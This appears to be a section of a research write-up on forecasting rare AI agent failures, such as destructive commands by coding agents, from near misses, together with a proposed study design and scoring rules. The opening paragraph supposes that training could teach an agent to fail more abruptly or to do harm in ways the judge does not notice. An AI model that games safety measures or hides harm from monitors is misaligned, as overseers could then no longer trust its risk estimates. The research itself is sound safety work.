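If developers train agents to have fewer near misses, near misses may become less useful for predicting failures. Suppose a developer penalizes an agent whenever it writes a dangerous command and then cancels it. The agent could learn not to write such commands or to send them immediately, and either change would reduce the number of canceled commands.

A measure based on restarts is harder to cheat. If training lowers the average harm probability at a fixed step, it must also lower the failure rate in the test environment. But training could still remove near misses by making failures more abrupt, or teach the agent to do harm in ways the judge doesn't notice. This kind of concern is realistic, because in Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, training for predictable risk sometimes made the risk higher. Developers can reduce the danger by reserving some tasks,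 starting states and judges for the final measurement.

### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would forecast several models' deployment failure rates before release, once from failure counts and once from near misses, and then compare both forecasts with the actual rates.

The harm has to be rare in testing but measurable in deployment. Destructive commands by coding agents might be suitable. If an agent issues a destructive command in 1 of every 10,000 runs, a test of 5,000 runs has a 61% chance of showing none. A million runs in deployment would contain about 100, enough to measure the rate to within about 10%.

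Both methods should start from the same real tasks and use the same judge, so that neither benefits from more realistic tests. They should also get the same amount of compute. One team would use all of it for ordinary runs and count failures. The other would do fewer ordinary runs and use the remaining compute for restarts or splitting, including choosing where to restart. The study should also include a forecast that repeats the previous model's deployment rate, since Deployment Simulation didn't beat that forecast overall.

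Testing one model wouldn't be enough to show whether near misses predict deployment failures better than failure counts do. If near misses really gave the better forecast 75% of the time, researchers would need about 23 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Comparisons across several kinds of harm in one model aren't fully independent, because a single change in training can affect them all.

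Before each release, the researchers should publish their forecasts, scoring rule and instructions for the judge, and fix the period in which they will measure the deployment rate. Williams and colleagues used the second and third weeks after release, and found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next.

The scoring rule needs care. For their main statistical tests, Williams and colleagues scored a forecast rate q against K failures in N responses by

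−[K ln q + (N − K) ln(1 − q)]

and divided by N. A lower score is better, and on average the true rate gets the lowest. But suppose a million runs contain 20 failures. Before the division, a forecast of 100 failures scores 48 points worse than a perfect forecast, while a forecast of 4 scores only 16 points worse. Both are wrong by a factor of five, yet the rule is more lenient towards the underestimate. Common behaviors also dominate the average. In the comparison with the previous model's rates, 3 of the 20 categories accounted for more than 90% of the net difference. A study of rare harm should therefore score each kind of harm separately and add a second score that penalizes underestimates more heavily, such as Parulekar and Liu's loss.

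Finally, the study should test forecasts both for models that do the same work as their predecessors and for models that gain a new tool or lose a safeguard. If near misses gave better forecasts than failure counts only when conditions were stable, their benefit would be a less noisy estimate of the same failure rate. If they also gave better forecasts after a change, developers would have a reason to measure them even when failures are common enough to count.

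Only developers have the deployment records needed for the full study. Outside researchers could run a smaller version with an open model by treating a very large set of ordinary runs as the deployment. That would test whether near misses reduce noise for the same amount of compute, but not whether the results carry over to real users.
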